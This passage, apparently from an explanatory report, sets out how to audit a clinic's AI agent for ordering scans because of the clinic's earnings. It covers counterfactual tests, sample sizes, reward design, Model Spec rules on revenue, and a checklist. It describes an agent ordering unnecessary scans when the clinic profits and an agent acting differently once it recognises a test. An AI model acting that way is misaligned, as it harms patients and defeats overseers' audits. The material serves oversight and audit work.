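| 200 | 108 | 72 | 36 | 8 |
| Nothing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| A loss of 200 | 78 | 64 | 14 | 16 |

The agent orders 20% more scans when the clinic profits from them, and 16 of the 18 extra scans are unnecessary. It orders fewer in the third version, where the clinic would lose money, so its orders seem to follow the clinic's earnings in both directions. If scans had risen in that version too, merely mentioning gains and losses might have caused the increase. A study by So found a similar effect of wording when a request for "sound business judgment" changed models' decisions without mentioning profit.

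The clinic earned nothing from the 20 unnecessary scans in the second row, so they have another cause. They may come from the agent's training, or from the clinic's choice of a model that orders many scans. An auditor who looked only at the difference between versions would miss them.

### How many cases the test needs

Agents do not always make the same decision twice, so part of the difference in scans may be due to chance. The useful evidence comes from patients whose decision changed. Suppose 24 patients got a scan only when the clinic profited, and 6 got one only when it earned nothing. If earnings made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests.

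A rough formula gives the number of patients needed:

patients = 7.85 × (share of decisions that change − rise²) ÷ rise²

The figure of 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. In the example, the share of patients who get a scan rises by 0.06, from 30% to 36%, and 10% of decisions change, so the test needs about 210 patients. If each version saw different patients, it would need about 960 for each version, because differences between the patients would hide much of the effect.

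The 100 trials per condition in the flight-booking experiments were enough to show the large differences between models, but would usually be too few to detect a rise from 30% to 36%. An agent whose decisions vary more needs a larger test. If 20% of decisions changed, with the same rise, the auditor would need about 430 patients. The auditor can run one version twice beforehand to measure how much the agent's decisions vary on their own.

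### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may order fewer scans if it recognises that it is in a test, for instance because the patients have implausible names or the instructions mention the clinic's earnings too explicitly. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model might not follow the rule, so an auditor should not rely on it.

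An agent is less likely to recognise a test that uses real cases with the names removed. The auditor can compare the test results with what the agent does at work. If it orders scans for 30% of patients in the test and 40% of similar patients at the clinic, it may have recognised the test, or the patients may differ in ways the auditor has missed. Either way, the auditor should examine more of the real orders. Randomly reviewing past orders largely avoids the risk that the agent recognises a test, because it placed those orders for real patients and could not know which ones somebody would check.

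### Actions that changed nothing

For cheaper actions, an auditor can measure how often an action made no difference to the result, much as researchers have counted negative scans. In one test, Wu, Lee and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions into groups of low, middle and high accuracy. When the model had to search the web, 154 of 500 descriptions moved to a higher group and 56 moved to a lower one. The other 290 (58%) stayed in the same group, though some may have improved slightly.

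A deployer could use its own logs to test whether an agent's actions affected the outcome. It would take a sample of finished tasks, remove the result of one action from each, have the agent finish the task again and compare the outcomes. It should also rerun some tasks without removing anything, to see how often the outcome changes by chance.

A high share of actions that changed nothing suggests waste but doesn't prove it. An agent that checks the date before buying a ticket will usually find that the date was right, but the check may still have been worth making. Removing steps one at a time can also overcount waste. If an agent looks up the same price twice, removing either lookup changes nothing, so both count as waste even though the agent needs one of them. The auditor should therefore also test removing repeated steps together.

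### Before and after a change in price

When a deployer changes how it charges, its customers can look for a change in the agent's behaviour, as GAO did with doctors who began to self-refer. Suppose a vendor moves some customers from a flat fee to a charge per action, and their agents go from 5.0 to 6.0 actions per task. Over the same months, the agents of customers who kept the flat fee go from 5.0 to 5.5. The price change explains at most about half an action per task, if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison is much weaker if customers chose which group to join.

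A customer or auditor can keep a copy of the agent from before the price change and run both versions on the same tasks. This is a better comparison than GAO could make with doctors, because the work is identical. It would still miss a change the vendor made a year later, or extra work that arises because the vendor encourages users to ask for more. The copy may also stop working if the model's developer withdraws the model.

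### What developers' rules tell a model about money

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, which sets rules for how its models should behave, bars a model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT, and the model should explain that the free version may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the rule as a commitment to put the user's benefit ahead of revenue and ahead of time on the site that does not benefit the user. OpenAI also states that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

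The 2025 rule offers little protection from the clinic, because the clinic is a model provider's customer, not a provider. OpenAI calls such customers developers, and their instructions generally take priority over those of users. In another example, OpenAI accepts a shop telling its agent to steer customers towards the shop's own products. It gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business. The risk of losing business may restrain shops, but patients seldom choose a clinic for its software.

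Other parts of OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec are more useful. Under them, actions should be in proportion to the user's goal, and the side effects to minimise include spending money and even generating text, since that can use up the user's time and money. A model that followed these rules would not order a scan merely because the clinic owned a scanner. However, a developer could still argue that its own instructions had set the goal.

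OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with rules organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz found it similar to the old version in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged. However, OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the highest level, which nobody can override, to the level of users' instructions. In the 2025 version, a developer could explicitly override default rules at that level. But OpenAI also tells models in the new version not to get around a restriction by delegating the work, which should make it harder to evade a limit on scans through a second agent.

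According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. This approach could help in situations that no rule covers, but it makes Claude's behavior harder to predict when a clinic prefers scans.

No set of rules guarantees behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says its published tests of how well they follow it cover text conversations and that it measures agents' behaviour internally, so a clinic has to test its own agent. The clinic should also leave revenue targets out of the agent's instructions and repeat the test after every change of wording, since even telling a model to put customers first can backfire, as it did with GPT-5.1.

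### Giving credit for not acting

A developer that trains the clinic's agent needs to reward it for correctly leaving a patient unscanned. The obvious method, giving one point for scanning a patient who turns out to have a useful finding and one point for not scanning a patient who has none, would cause severe undertreatment. The agent would earn more points on average by not scanning anyone whose chance of a useful finding was below 0.50, but the right threshold is 0.15. A patient with a 0.30 chance would miss a scan worth 300 on average.

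The scores must reflect what each outcome is worth to the patient. In the scan model, a scan with a useful finding is worth 2,000 minus the 300 the patient gives up.

| Decision and outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Scan, useful finding | 1,700 |
| Scan, nothing useful | −300 |
| No scan | 0 |

At a probability of 0.15, the expected gain and expected loss are both 255, so the agent learns the right threshold. Not acting scores zero, which is 300 more than an unnecessary scan. The table does not include the clinic's earnings. The developer needs training cases in which every patient had a scan, because otherwise nobody knows what a scan would have found in patients who didn't have one.

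A further safeguard should catch agents that do too little, because an audit that counts only unnecessary actions would miss them. In tests by Wu, Lee and colleagues, a Mistral model never chose to search the web when describing people and places. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it had to search every time.

Before releasing a new version of the agent, the clinic should count both the unnecessary scans that version orders and the necessary ones it misses. It should set a separate limit for each, so that a version that misses too much disease fails even if it saves money. After release, the clinic can follow up a sample of patients whom the agent advised to wait and check how many later needed treatment.

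### A checklist for the clinic's agent

A clinic that cannot take all these steps at once should take them in order. The first four protect patients directly, and the rest help to find out why the agent orders too many or too few scans.

1. **Record every decision.** Log each scan the agent orders or advises against, with its reason and what the clinic earns. Send a copy outside the clinic at once.
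2. **Hold non-urgent scans.** Set up the booking system to refuse an order until a reviewer approves it. Let urgent cases through and review them the next day.
3. **Use an independent reviewer.** Have the insurer or regulator choose the reviewer and pay the same fee for either answer. Hide the clinic's earnings from the reviewer.
4. **Look for missed scans.** Each month, review 50 patients whom the agent advised to wait, and follow up on how they did.
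5. **Clean up the instructions.** Remove revenue targets and any preference for the clinic's own scanner.
6. **Test each new version.** Run at least 210 past cases with the clinic's earnings present, absent and reversed, and more if the agent's decisions vary a lot. Reject a version that exceeds the limit for unnecessary or missed scans.
7. **Check the money.** Each quarter, have an auditor compare the earnings in the log with the clinic's accounts, including rebates, rent and payments to related companies.
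8. **Keep the old version.** After any change in how the clinic charges or what it earns, run the old and new agents on the same cases.
9. **Sample the cheap actions.** Twice a year, estimate how many searches and record lookups changed nothing.
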